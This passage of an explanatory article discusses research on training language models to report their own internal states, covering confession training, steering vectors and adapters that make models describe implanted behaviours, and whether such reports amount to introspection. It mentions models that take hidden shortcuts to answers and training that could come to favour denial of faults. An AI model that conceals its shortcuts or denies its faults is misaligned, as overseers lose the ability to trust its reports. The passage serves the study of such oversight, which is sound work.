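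Confession training rewards confessions separately from answers to avoid the problem that Google found. This separation would be hard to maintain if developers began using confessions to decide which answers to reward. Admitting a fault would then lower the model's reward again, and training would start to favor denial.

### Self-reflection or a built-in gauge

The reports in these experiments look more like readings from a car's fuel gauge, which shows an internal state without any reflection, than like self-reflection. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a single fixed vector at one layer of a Qwen model made it describe its implanted behaviours 2.38 times as often. They conclude that the information was already in the model and that an adapter mainly helps the model put it into words. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

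Geiping deliberately leaves the question open for his own models. His definition of proprioception does not require that a dedicated monitoring circuit produce the report. He argues that distinguishing such a circuit from a parallel computation would be as hard as settling whether models introspect. None of these methods has yet provided evidence of the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require.

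When engineers anticipate a fault, they can create it in some runs, leave other runs unchanged, and measure how often the model reports it correctly. If the reports are reliable, they are useful whether or not anything in the model represents the fault as its own.

The distinction matters more for faults that nobody anticipated, because a detector for one kind of fault may not respond to another. The models that Rivera and Africa trained missed vectors unlike those they were trained on, and adapters tend to describe behaviours from their training examples even in models that lack those behaviours. A system that represented its own processing as abnormal should respond to a wider range of faults, though it might still be unable to name them.

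Training a model to report a state also requires correct labels, so engineers must already have another way to measure that state. If they want to know which expert a router chose, they can record the choice directly and avoid the errors that a trained report adds. A trained report is more useful when the measurement takes a lot of work, as with the 1,523 prompts that Yoshida and colleagues gave each model. It is also more useful when nobody can make the measurement at the time, as when a user wants to know whether the model took a hidden shortcut to its answer.

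Training a model to report states that researchers can check might also make its reports about uncheckable states more accurate. Geiping looked for such effects after training his models to report their routing. The models less often claimed human attributes, such as being able to scratch their heads. They also did slightly better on questions about how they would respond to hypothetical sentences. Their honesty and truthfulness were broadly unchanged.
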